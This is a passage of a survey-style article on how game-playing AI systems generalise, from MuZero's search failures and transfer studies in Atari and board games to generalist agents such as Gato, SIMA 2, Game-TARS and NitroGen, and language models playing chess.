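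MuZero's search can fail for a similar reason. Unverzagt trained a MuZero-style program on noughts and crosses and then checked its choices throughout the game, including in positions that good players never reach. After full training, it still made about 340 bad decisions. Self-play had consisted mostly of good moves, so the program had little experience of what follows a bad one. In one position that followed a bad move, the model overestimated a losing move, so the search chose it.

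To fix this, Unverzagt started each training game with more random moves and switched to normal play at a random point. This took the program into unfamiliar positions while still showing it how good play would continue. The average number of bad decisions fell to 0.8. Programs that are given the rules can also have this weakness. Unverzagt took the idea from attacks on KataGo, a strong Go program based on AlphaZero. Amateurs could beat it by steering the game into positions that its self-play had never covered.

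### What a learned model leaves for people to do

The four programs in this section needed different things for a new game.

| | DQN | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for looking ahead | Not used | Learned, except the legal moves in the real position | Learned | Learned |
| A running copy of the game | For training | For training | For training | Only for testing |
| Reward | Game score, reduced to +1 or −1 | Score or final result | Task reward, such as 12 items in Minecraft | 20 tasks marked in recordings |
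| Human play | None | None | None | 2,541 hours |
| Training | One run per game | One run per game | One run per task | One model for Minecraft |

With a learned model, people no longer have to supply the rules in a form that the search can use, though they still have to supply everything else. How much work this saves depends on the game. The rules of Go are easy to program, so MuZero's gain over AlphaZero there is mostly scientific. An Atari game already exists as software, but its code was not written for searching. Nobody could write out the rules for a robot in a kitchen. Learning the model let one method cover both board games and video games, which had previously required different methods.

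Learning a model of a game requires a lot of experience. CadiaPlayer could read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing within minutes, while MuZero had to play for years of game time to learn what the rules specify. MuZero and DreamerV3 are general methods, but the systems they produce are narrow. MuZero's chess model, for example, predicts only the consequences of chess moves, so the resulting player is no broader than AlphaZero's.

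A model trained on more varied material might generalize further. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 learned from many kinds of video, but according to Hafner and colleagues such models still have trouble with the exact mechanics of a game. In their own, more modest test, they gave Dreamer 4's world model recorded actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. For two other regions, the fiery Nether and the End, it received video without any record of which keys the players had pressed.

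The model could still predict what actions would do in those regions. On two measures of picture accuracy, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that came from training with all the actions. What it had learned about the controls carried over to places with different scenery, blocks and items. But it needed to be trained on video of those places, since an earlier version trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions for the Nether. The test measured only the predictions, not whether an agent could play there.

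## Whether skill in one game carries over to another

To find out whether skill carries over, researchers train a program and then test it on an unseen level, a changed mode of the same game or a different game held out of training. They test it either zero-shot, meaning with no further training, or after fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned network's score should be compared with the score of a network that started from random weights and got the same extra training, because that network will learn something too. If the fine-tuned network scores higher, its earlier training helped. Researchers call the opposite result, where earlier training lowers the score, negative transfer.

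### New levels

A classic Atari game looks nearly the same every time, so a program might score well by memorising what to do at each moment. To test for this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels that vary in layout, graphics and enemy positions. They trained a separate program for each game on between 100 and 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and tested it on new levels without further training.

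In almost every game, programs that trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, a larger training set also improved scores on the training levels, probably because the easier levels prepared the program for harder ones.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues always presented the training levels in the same order, roughly as Atari games do, and a program had to finish each level to reach the next. Most programs became competent at the first several levels, but when the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. High scores on a fixed set of levels can therefore be very misleading about what a program has learned.

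Success on new levels is a modest kind of transfer. All 16 games use the same picture size and the same 15 actions, so a network trained on one would run on another, but the experiments did not test transfer between games. Luo and colleagues point out that a different game can change what the actions do and what the player's goal is.

### New modes of the same game

Many Atari games came with alternative modes, which their designers added to entertain players. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the ordinary versions of four games, for 50 million frames each, and then tested it on nine variants of those games.

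The table shows five of the nine. The original training of the "regularised" networks used two methods to discourage memorising: a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Fine-tuning lasted another 50 million frames.

| Variant | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Regularised, then fine-tuned | From scratch, 50 million frames | From scratch, 100 million frames |
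|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,425 | 5,027 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 926 | 1,034 | 754 | 980 |

In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. A person would go up and avoid the cars in every mode, but DQN had evidently learned something more specific. In heavier traffic it scored 0.2, while repeating the single best action throughout the game would have scored 5.0. In eight of the nine variants, DQN without training on the new variant did worse than a new DQN trained on it from scratch for 50 million frames. In the ninth, neither scored more than 0.1.

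Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway player at intervals during its training. Its score in the ordinary game kept improving, but in two of the three variants its score rose at first and then fell with further training.

Fine-tuning gave much better results. The fine-tuned regularised networks beat networks trained from scratch for 50 million frames in eight of the nine variants, and beat those trained for 100 million frames in six. But without regularisation, fine-tuning produced negative transfer in both Hero variants. Freeway may also make the method look better than it is, because points are so rare in heavy traffic that an untrained network hardly ever scores, and one that already tends to go up will score sooner even if it has learned nothing else useful.

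### Altered boards and related board games

AlphaZero-style programs can be just as sensitive. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) invented a game of four in a row on a seven-by-seven board with one blocked square. The first player can force a win wherever the block is. They trained an AlphaZero-style program for two weeks with the block in the centre, then had it move first against a minimax program with a hand-made evaluation function.

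With the block in the centre, it won all 100 games. When Tan and Motani moved the block one square diagonally, it lost all 100, even though the same winning sequence of moves works on both boards. Giving it ten times as much search made no difference. The minimax program won every game as first player on both boards.

That one position makes the program look worse than it was. Tan and Motani then tested all 49 positions of the block, playing ten games with each. The table shows the share of games the program won.

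| Block positions used in training | 100 simulations per move | 1,000 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 74% |
| Two | 62% | 85% |
| Three | 90% | 99% |

Search made up for much of what the network had not learned, and a little variety in training helped even more. When the network trained on only one position, the block never moved, so the network did not need to learn what a block does.

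AlphaZero's network accepts only one board size, so it cannot play on a larger one. Some later designs avoid this limit. According to *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024), one earlier program treated the board as a graph of connected points and could play Othello on boards from five to 16 squares wide, so it could learn on a small board before moving to a larger one.

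Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, moved trained networks between board games in Ludii, a library of more than 500 games that encodes positions and moves automatically. They matched the inputs of the two games, so if both have a grid for the first player's pieces, the weights attached to that grid carry over. In a zero-shot test, an input with no counterpart in the old game gets weights of zero. They report a number of successful transfers, both between variants of one game and between different games, some zero-shot and some after fine-tuning. But the matching ignores differences in the rules, so it would treat ordinary and reversed noughts and crosses as the same game.

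### One network for many games

Another approach is to train one network on many games from the start. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) did this for Connect Four, Othello and Gomoku (five in a row). The network uses a transformer, the design behind most language models, which can process a list of any length. Each square of the board is one item in the list, so the board can be any size, and an extra item identifies the game. With a single set of weights, the network came close to AlphaZero's strength at all three games. But the item that identifies the game is a code with one entry for each training game, so a fourth game would need a new entry and more training.

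Transformers can also learn from recorded play. A language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, and a recorded game can be written as a sequence of tokens that represent pictures, actions and rewards. Once a network has learned to predict the next action in such records, it can play by repeatedly predicting an action and carrying it out.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a network in this way on 41 Atari games. Each moment in a game becomes 39 tokens: 36 for patches of the picture and one each for the points still to come, the action and the reward. The network processes four moments at a time. Its training data, 4.1 billion moments or about 160 billion tokens, came from DQN players at every stage of learning.

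Much of this recorded play was bad, and simply copying it would produce a mediocre player. This is why the sequence includes the points still to come. Before each action, the network predicts a probability for every possible future score R from −20 to 100 (each gain or loss counts as one point, as in DQN). The program then shifts these probabilities towards high scores:

adjusted log P(R) = log P(R) + 10 × (R + 20) / 120

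Suppose the network gives a 90% chance of 20 more points and a 10% chance of 50. The adjustment multiplies the odds of 50 against 20 by e<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12, which raises the chance of 50 to 58%. The program then picks a score at random from the adjusted probabilities, and the network predicts the action that goes with it. A score with almost no chance before the adjustment stays unlikely after it, so the program favors high scores but rarely aims for one that it can't reach from the current position.

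The largest version had 200 million weights and took eight days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Its average score over the middle half of the games was 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for the play it learned from. It beat plain behaviour cloning on 31 of the 41 games. Separate players trained for each game were still stronger overall, and the average doesn't show the network's failures on some games. In Bank Heist it scored only 5 points, while a DQN-style network that learned all 41 games by playing them scored 1,070.

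Lee and colleagues kept five games out of training: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each game, using 1% of the recorded play available for it. The fine-tuned copies did better on all five games than networks first trained in other ways, and larger versions of the network adapted better.

How much of this came from experience with other games is less clear. The only network that Lee and colleagues trained from scratch on the 1% used a different method, called CQL, which had done badly throughout the study. A fairer comparison is with a CQL network that had experience of the 41 games, which did better than the one trained from scratch. This suggests that practice on other Atari games helps, but it does not show how much it helps the transformer. Lee and colleagues did not report a zero-shot test.

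### Gato

Gato, which DeepMind announced in the same month, applied the idea far beyond Atari. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022, *A Generalist Agent*) turned text, images, button presses and the movements of robot joints into tokens, and trained one network with 1.2 billion weights on all of them. Gato learned 604 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Text and images made up 15% of its training, and recorded behaviour made up the rest.

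Many tasks look alike and Gato receives no label identifying them, so a test normally begins with part of a successful demonstration, which Gato then continues. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On Atari it matched or beat the average human at 23 games, but the specialist programs that produced its training data were still better.

Both projects produced one network in place of many, but they depended on those specialists for training data. Lee and colleagues used records from two DQN training runs for each of their 41 games, and someone had to train an expert program for almost every simulated task that Gato learned. Some adjustment for each game may still be useful after training. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) criticise such systems for relying heavily on human expertise, and propose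 calculating a suitable target score for each game from the recorded play.

### Storing many skills and sharing them

If a network plays 41 games, its scores on those games can't show whether it has learned things that are useful in all of them or has stored 41 separate skills in the same weights.

Training on several games can even make a network worse at each. Suppose one weight affects two games, and its best value is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Training on both at once moves the weight to near 0, which suits neither game. Training on the first game and then the second moves it to near −1, and the network forgets the first game. Researchers call both effects interference, and the second one catastrophic forgetting. A larger network has more capacity to handle the games separately, if it can identify which one it is playing.

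Gato may be a case of interference. Reed and colleagues trained another network of the same size on Atari alone, and it reached human level on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so the specialist may also have trained more on Atari. The researchers expected a larger Gato to do better, but had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

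Fujita's network played about as well after learning three board games together as after learning one, and sometimes better, so interference isn't inevitable. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later model for robotics, video games and computer interfaces, and suggests that data from one area may improve performance in another when the two have something in common.

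Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato's skills helped with new tasks by keeping four tasks out of training, then fine-tuning a smaller version, with 364 million weights, on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared networks previously trained on all the remaining data, only on tasks from the same family, only on text and images, or not at all.

| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training |
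|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Training on everything helped most, followed by the same family. Text and images did not help. |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | The order was the same, but the gap between the first two was smaller. Text and images made the result worse. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | The same family was enough to come close to the maximum score. Text and images also helped. |
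| Boxing, an Atari game | None of the earlier training helped, and the network that started from nothing seemed to do best. |

Boxing is the only classic video game of the four, and the most general training did not help with it, even though Gato had learned dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that its images looked too different from the rest of the data. They also cite an earlier study by Andrei Rusu and colleagues, which found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy. Lee and colleagues got better results on their five games, but they trained only on Atari and used a different method, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

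Transfer was much stronger on the real robot. Gato had learned to stack a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated examples, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. The arm, the cameras and most of the movements were the same in both tasks, and only the colours and shapes of the blocks changed.

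### Agents that adapt as they play

Fine-tuning still requires a training run for each new game. An alternative is to train an agent on so many games that it learns how to handle an unfamiliar one. DeepMind tried this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate a vast number of landscapes and games for one or more players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes training agents there in generations, with each generation first learning from the best agent of the previous one. On games kept out of training, the final agents failed completely at only a small percentage of tasks, and those were impossible for people too. With some fine-tuning, the agents also quickly learned harder games from outside the usual range.

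AdA (Adaptive Agent), the successor that DeepMind announced in 2023, put more emphasis on learning during play. It gets several attempts at the same unfamiliar task, and its training rewards good results across all of them, so exploring early is worthwhile if it improves later attempts. The weights do not change during a test, but AdA keeps a memory of what it has tried and what happened, and its network has learned to use that memory. On held-out tasks in a new version of XLand, it improved over a few attempts about as fast as people did.

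This is better evidence that an agent has become less narrow than a high score on 41 familiar games, because nobody had to retrain it for a new task. But every XLand game has the same physics, kind of body and controls. AdA can work out what happens when two unfamiliar objects touch, but it can't enter a chess move. People also had to build a world that could produce enough different games, and the agent needed an enormous amount of training. SIMA 2 and NitroGen later applied the idea of common controls to commercial video games.

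Demonstrations offer another way to adapt without training. Gato was meant to learn new tasks from a demonstration at the start of its input, but early tests showed no significant benefit. The input holds only 1,024 tokens, and a single picture can take up more than a hundred of them, so only a few moments of the demonstration fit.

REGENT, which Kaustubh Sridhar and colleagues presented in 2024, gets around this by using recordings, supplied by people, of a person or program playing the new game. At each step, it searches the recordings for the situations most like the current one and gives them to its network, together with the actions taken in them. The closer the match, the more its choice follows the recorded action. Without any change to its weights, REGENT could act in games and robot tasks absent from its training, and it did better than larger generalist agents trained on far more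 data.

Sridhar and colleagues also tested a much simpler program, which finds the most similar situation in the recordings and copies the action taken there. It was surprisingly competitive with the generalist agents, although it had learned nothing from other games. Much of REGENT's ability at a new game may therefore come from the recordings of that game. People don't have to train REGENT again for a new game, but they still have to find a competent player and record its play.

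## Agents that play many video games through the same controls

AdA could adapt to an unfamiliar game partly because every game in XLand has the same controls. Commercial video games differ far more from one another, but people play most of them by looking at a screen and using either a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad. From 2024 onwards, several companies trained agents to play commercial games this way.

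### One interface for every game

The alternative to shared controls is to give a program commands written for one game, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar in StarCraft II. Such commands make playing easier. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in the dungeon game NetHack in which a model, without training, made nearly three times as much progress with a library of ready-made skills as with basic actions. Google's Gemini 4 also finished Minecraft using a library of commands rather than a keyboard and mouse. But someone has to write the commands for each game, and a network trained to give orders in StarCraft has no outputs for Minecraft.

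*Game-TARS* (2025), a paper by ByteDance's Seed team, removes this obstacle by reducing play on a computer to three raw input operations: moving the mouse by some distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing one or more keys. Every recording then has the same format, a series of pictures paired with operations, so one network can train on all of them. The trained network can also start on a new game without any change to its outputs.

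The shared format has drawbacks too. The space bar may make a character jump in one game and do something else in another, and the same mouse movement turns the view further at a higher sensitivity setting. ByteDance also found that with less than 10 billion tokens of training data, its three operations did worse in Minecraft than actions that specify a point on the screen to click or drag, and that they were worthwhile only with much more data.

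### SIMA

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) introduced SIMA, the Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. SIMA receives the screen image and a short written instruction, such as "climb the ladder", and controls the keyboard and mouse without access to the game's code. DeepMind partnered with eight studios to use nine games, including No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, and also used four research environments.

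SIMA's training data came from people. In some sessions, one player watched and gave instructions while another carried them out. In others, people played freely, then watched the recording and wrote down instructions that would have led to what they did. DeepMind tested SIMA on 600 basic skills, each taking about ten seconds.

DeepMind's SIMA agent, trained on all the games, scored about 65% higher than agents trained on a single game each. When DeepMind left one game out of the training, SIMA still scored about 90% as high on that game as an agent trained only on it. Without instructions, SIMA scored just over 30% as high as the single-game agents. It tended to do common things such as gathering resources instead of going where it should.

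The 90% result is impressive for a zero-shot test, since DQN often failed when only the game mode changed. But it was measured against another version of SIMA, not a strong player, and the tasks were very short. Tasks such as turning left or opening a map work much the same way in many 3D games. When DeepMind later tried SIMA on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it managed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

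### Game-TARS

Game-TARS, which ByteDance announced in October 2025, used far more data. It started from a pretrained model for text and images and trained on another 526 billion tokens, then on about 40 billion in a second stage. The gameplay recordings covered more than 500 games and over 20,000 hours. ByteDance also mixed in about 200 billion tokens of general material, such as captioned images and videos, and records of agents writing code or using websites.

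Some of the players thought aloud as they played. Software transcribed their speech and attached it to the actions that followed. Game-TARS learned from this to write out its reasoning at some moments and act without doing so at others.

Copying players at the level of key presses has a peculiar difficulty. A player who walks forward holds down a key for many steps, so over 90% of the recorded actions repeat the one before. A network can predict most of them by copying its own last action, without learning when to stop or turn. ByteDance therefore gave repeated actions less weight in training:

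weight = (1/2)<sup>k − 1</sup>

Here k is the number of steps in a row with the same action, including the current one. If a player walks forward for four steps, the steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With equal weights, the network correctly predicted 59% of all actions but only 12% of non-repeated ones. With the reduced weights, the figures were 47% and 39%. Despite its lower overall accuracy, the second network played better, and the success rate in Minecraft combat rose from 15% to 22%.

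To handle keys whose function changes, the researchers randomly reassigned keys in the recordings and stated the new assignments in the prompt. If X now meant "move forward", the network had to use the prompt to choose X instead of defaulting to W. They also multiplied the mouse movements by random factors, so the network had to infer the mouse sensitivity from how the view responded.

Game-TARS succeeded at 72% of exploration and object tasks in Minecraft, 55% of tasks in crafting menus and 66% of combat tasks. The best earlier agents managed 42%, 37% and 32%. The tasks were new to Game-TARS, but Minecraft was part of its training. ByteDance also tested it on four browser games that were not part of its training, and it beat new human players at two of them, a jumping game and a flying game. This comparison is rough, because Game-TARS's result was the best of at least five runs and the software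 paused the game while the network chose its actions.

ByteDance's most useful experiment varied the training data. A model trained with the keyboard-and-mouse format and no data from other games had a 42% success rate in Minecraft. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the rate to 65%, and adding the general material and agent records raised it to 72%. Training on other games evidently helped with Minecraft, although the experiment changed the amount and variety of data at the same time.

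### NitroGen

Paying people to record their play is expensive, and ordinary gameplay videos do not show which buttons the player pressed. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, found a free source of this information. Some people who publish gameplay videos add a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, on which the buttons light up as they press them. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, collected 71,000 hours of such videos and extracted the actions in three steps:

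1. Software compared 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of gamepads to find where the gamepad was.
2. A network read the positions of the joysticks and the state of each button from pairs of consecutive frames. In tests, it was right about the buttons in 96% of frames.
3. The researchers threw out stretches in which the player did nothing more than half the time, because a network trained on them tended to do nothing too.

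They also covered up the gamepad in the training videos. Otherwise, NitroGen could have read the answer from the corner of the screen.

About 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games remained. Fifteen games had over 1,000 hours each and together made up more than a third of the total. Action role-playing games accounted for 35% of the hours.

NitroGen takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions, each specifying the states of 16 buttons and the positions of two joysticks. It takes no written instructions and cannot plan far ahead. Magne and colleagues tested it on 30 tasks in ten games, such as defeating a boss or reaching a place. It had some success in many of them without extra training for the game, and it did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have memorised.

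To test NitroGen on unseen games, researchers left one game out of its training, fine-tuned it on recordings of that game, and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and got the same recordings and computing time. Averaged over different amounts of data, the fine-tuned model's completion rate was 10% higher on a game viewed from above with randomly generated levels, and 25% higher on a 3D action role-playing game.

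The often-quoted gain of 52% is for combat tasks in the second game, with 30 hours of recordings. This gain is relative, so if the network that started from random weights had won 40% of its fights after training, the pretrained one would have won about 61%. The gain was 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks that depend on the game's own mechanics. Fighting and walking are similar in many games, and NitroGen had been pretrained on a lot of both. NitroGen was also fine-tuned on the game before being tested, so these results don't show that it can play an unseen game without further training.

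### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team took the opposite approach to NitroGen in *SIMA 2* (2025). Their agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model already trained on a wide range of text and images. SIMA 2 receives an instruction and video of the game, then writes its actions as text, which software converts into mouse movements and key presses, using up to 96 different keys. It can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user.

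Its training had three main ingredients:

- Recordings of people playing, with instructions, made up most of the data.
- A smaller set of good examples had reasoning and dialogue added by a larger Gemini model, to teach SIMA 2 how words relate to key presses.
- Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for completing tasks that software could check.

DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on seven commercial games and three research environments, and mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that it would not lose its other abilities. In these ten environments, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players. The human players would have scored higher with more time, as some tasks allowed only three seconds.

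SIMA 2 inherited abilities that its recorded gameplay didn't demonstrate. All its game training was in English, but it also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it interpreted this as the red house.

Training Gemini to play games weakened its other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. The 20% drop is larger than the "minor regression" DeepMind describes, but other researchers have reported a total loss of conversational ability after training only on actions.

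#### Unseen games

DeepMind kept Minecraft and ASKA, a 2024 Viking survival game, out of training for its main tests. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. Each category had 15 different starting situations, and SIMA 2 did not have to succeed in all of them for the category to count, so this result is not a 52% success rate.

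People who had played other video games but never Minecraft or ASKA succeeded on their first attempt at 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. DeepMind concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing such a game for the first time. The comparison holds only for the first few minutes of play, because people learned the basics within two or three tasks.

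ASKA is a better test than Minecraft because the internet is full of writing about Minecraft, and Gemini had learned a great deal about the game before SIMA 2 played it. Both games also resemble the training games, in which players gather resources, build and fight. A third game, The Gunk, has a story and an unfamiliar suction tool for cleaning up slime. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions along the way. It worked out from the on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the tool.

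#### Tasks it sets for itself

SIMA 2 can go on learning in a new game without human recordings. Gemini models take over two jobs that people would otherwise do:

1. One model looks at the game and proposes a task that seems achievable, such as picking up sticks.
2. SIMA 2 tries it.
3. Another model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the process repeats.

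DeepMind first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them at first and at all of them by the end, with a higher average score than people who had played ASKA for several hours. But Gemini had guided the training and also gave these scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini rewards. A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, provides better evidence. After this training, a person told the agent what to do next as it worked through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

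The game world can also be generated by a model. Genie 3 produces a world from a written description and responds to the keyboard and mouse. DeepMind had SIMA 2 practise in realistic city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, then tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks, so practice in one set of generated worlds helped in another. However, the tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, and a world model that has trouble reproducing exact game mechanics is less suitable for practising them.

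### What spreads from game to game

All these systems changed several things at once, so their results do not show what an agent learns from one game that it can use in another. Luo and colleagues report that *Scaling in Games* (Kuan Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the model size separately. Zhang's team continued training pretrained models on recorded play in 120 configurations.

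More data improved play in the games used for training, and more variety improved play in related games but did little for distant ones. Early in training, the models got better at using the interface, which helped them in games of all kinds. Later, they got better at particular worlds, and these gains were limited to the training games and related ones. For example, knowing that moving the mouse turns the camera is useful in nearly every game, while knowing which plants are edible in Valheim is useful in far fewer.

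NitroGen's results fit this pattern, with large gains in combat and hardly any in tasks peculiar to one game. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) shows the pattern more directly. It trains a model on different combinations of three skills in the game platform Roblox: shooting, getting past obstacles, and dodging. It then tests the model, without further training, on three games made with another game engine, each of which needs one of the skills. The scores run from 0 to 1.

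| Skills in training | Shooting game | Obstacle course | Dodging game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Obstacles | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Shooting and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| None (random play) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Each skill carried over to a new game with different graphics, but none substituted well for another. All the versions had practised with the same controls, but this helped them very little without the right skill. Adding obstacle training also nearly halved the score in the dodging game, because the model kept running forward and fell off. The same interference can occur in Atari networks. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which describes an agent for Minecraft alone, likewise notes that agents trained on many games often lose precision and reliability in long tasks.

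### Controls, data or the pretrained model

*From Game Generation to Game Playing* also compares several agents on five games, including the three above. None of the agents had trained on any of the five.

| Agent | Game training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-P2P | Over 8,300 hours of human play | 0.037 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of human play | 0.064 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2 billion weights | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.135 |
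| Zhang and colleagues, 9 billion weights | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.361 |
| GPT-5.5 | None specified | 0.463 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None specified | 0.473 |
| Script2Play, 4 billion weights | 150 hours of play by scripts | 0.640 |

Open-P2P, a model from *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), runs in real time on an ordinary graphics card and plays simple games competently. For Script2Play, the researchers' own agent, an AI model wrote both the training games and scripts that play them correctly, so no person had to record anything.

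Hours of recorded play are a very poor guide to the scores. The two agents with the most hours came last, and on the three games in the earlier table NitroGen averaged 0.060, compared with 0.032 for random play. NitroGen scored low partly because it cannot read instructions and its makers meant it as a starting point for fine-tuning. But Script2Play's success should also count for less, because its three kinds of training in Roblox match three of the five test games, and other researchers had published the test months before.

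The quality of the recordings matters too. *Game2Player* (2026) compared two copies of a model, each trained on 8.7 hours of Minecraft. The copy trained on scripted play beat the copy trained on human play by 10 to 18 percentage points on new tasks. The paper also reports that scripted play was the best training for games outside its collection, probably because the scripts time their key presses precisely.

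The pretrained model contributes a good deal. With the same 1,600 hours, Zhang's largest model scored well over twice as much as the middle one, although the smallest, at 0.168, slightly beat the middle one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every agent trained on human play. But game training was essential to SIMA 2. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after DeepMind worked on the prompts.

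Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, found SIMA 2 interesting when MIT Technology Review asked him about it in November 2025. Earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not gone well, and Togelius cited Gato as a system whose skills did not transfer widely. He considers playing in real time from the screen alone the hard way to play games.

For SIMA 2, DeepMind replaced the underlying model with Gemini, enlarged the tests, and added reasoning data and reinforcement learning. It did not test the effects of these changes separately, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement over SIMA 1 came from Gemini. The common controls probably made it possible to combine the data but added little skill by themselves. The recordings likely taught agents to use the controls and perform common skills, and their relevance probably mattered more than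 their volume. The pretrained model probably let agents understand instructions, recognise a campfire in an unfamiliar style and read what the buttons do, which are the abilities an agent most needs in its first minutes in a new game.

### What people still supply

An agent's inputs and outputs are the same for every game, so a new game doesn't need its own encoding, as each board game did for AlphaZero. Nobody has to program the rules either, since the game is its own simulator.

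These agents differ in how much help they need. SIMA 2 can start an unseen game with only an instruction, but someone has to keep giving it instructions because it has a short memory and struggles with long tasks. For the browser games, ByteDance gave Game-TARS the basic rules and a list of the controls. Before its tests on unseen games, NitroGen needed further training on recordings of each game. Magne and colleagues also wrote software that pauses a game's clock while NitroGen chooses its actions. The software works with many commercial games without changes to their code.

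Checking whether the agents had completed their tasks took a surprising amount of work. Commercial games rarely make this information available to other software, so DeepMind's researchers wrote programs that detect particular words or colours on the screen. For tasks that couldn't be checked this way, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded. When SIMA 2 practised by itself, Gemini judged the attempts, but DeepMind first had to adjust the scoring instructions until Gemini's scores agreed with people's preferences.

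The common interface also leaves out some games. NitroGen's data contains few strategy and simulation games, because people seldom play them with a gamepad. An agent for those games would need different recordings, even if it used the same buttons.

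## General-purpose models playing games they were not built for

The small Gemini model inside SIMA 2 could hardly play a game until Google DeepMind trained it on gameplay. The strongest models of late 2026 often need no such training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 learned mainly from text, images and code. They can work out how to play a new game with the same weights they use to answer questions and write software.

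### How a language model makes a move

A language model takes in text, and usually pictures, and produces text. The harness connects it to a game by running a loop:

1. The harness describes the current state of the game in words, numbers or a picture.
2. The model reasons about the situation and writes down an action.
3. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input.

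The weights don't change while the model plays, so anything it finds out about the game has to stay in its input or in notes it can look up. A long game produces more text than the input can hold. The harness may then cut off the oldest part or have the model replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. Some harnesses also let the model save files and write programs it can reuse.

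An action can be as small as one key press or as large as a program that makes the character walk across a landscape and dig up all the iron it finds.

### Chess and Pokémon

Unlike AlphaZero, which began chess with random moves, a language model is trained on text that includes the rules and many recorded games. In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, which had to play without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. The tournament ranked the models against one another, so it does not show how they would have done against a program like Stockfish. Much stronger models have appeared since.

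Choosing each move directly may also be a poor way for a language model to play a board game. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played Connect Four this way, it lost every game to a search program that used the model's own code for the rules.

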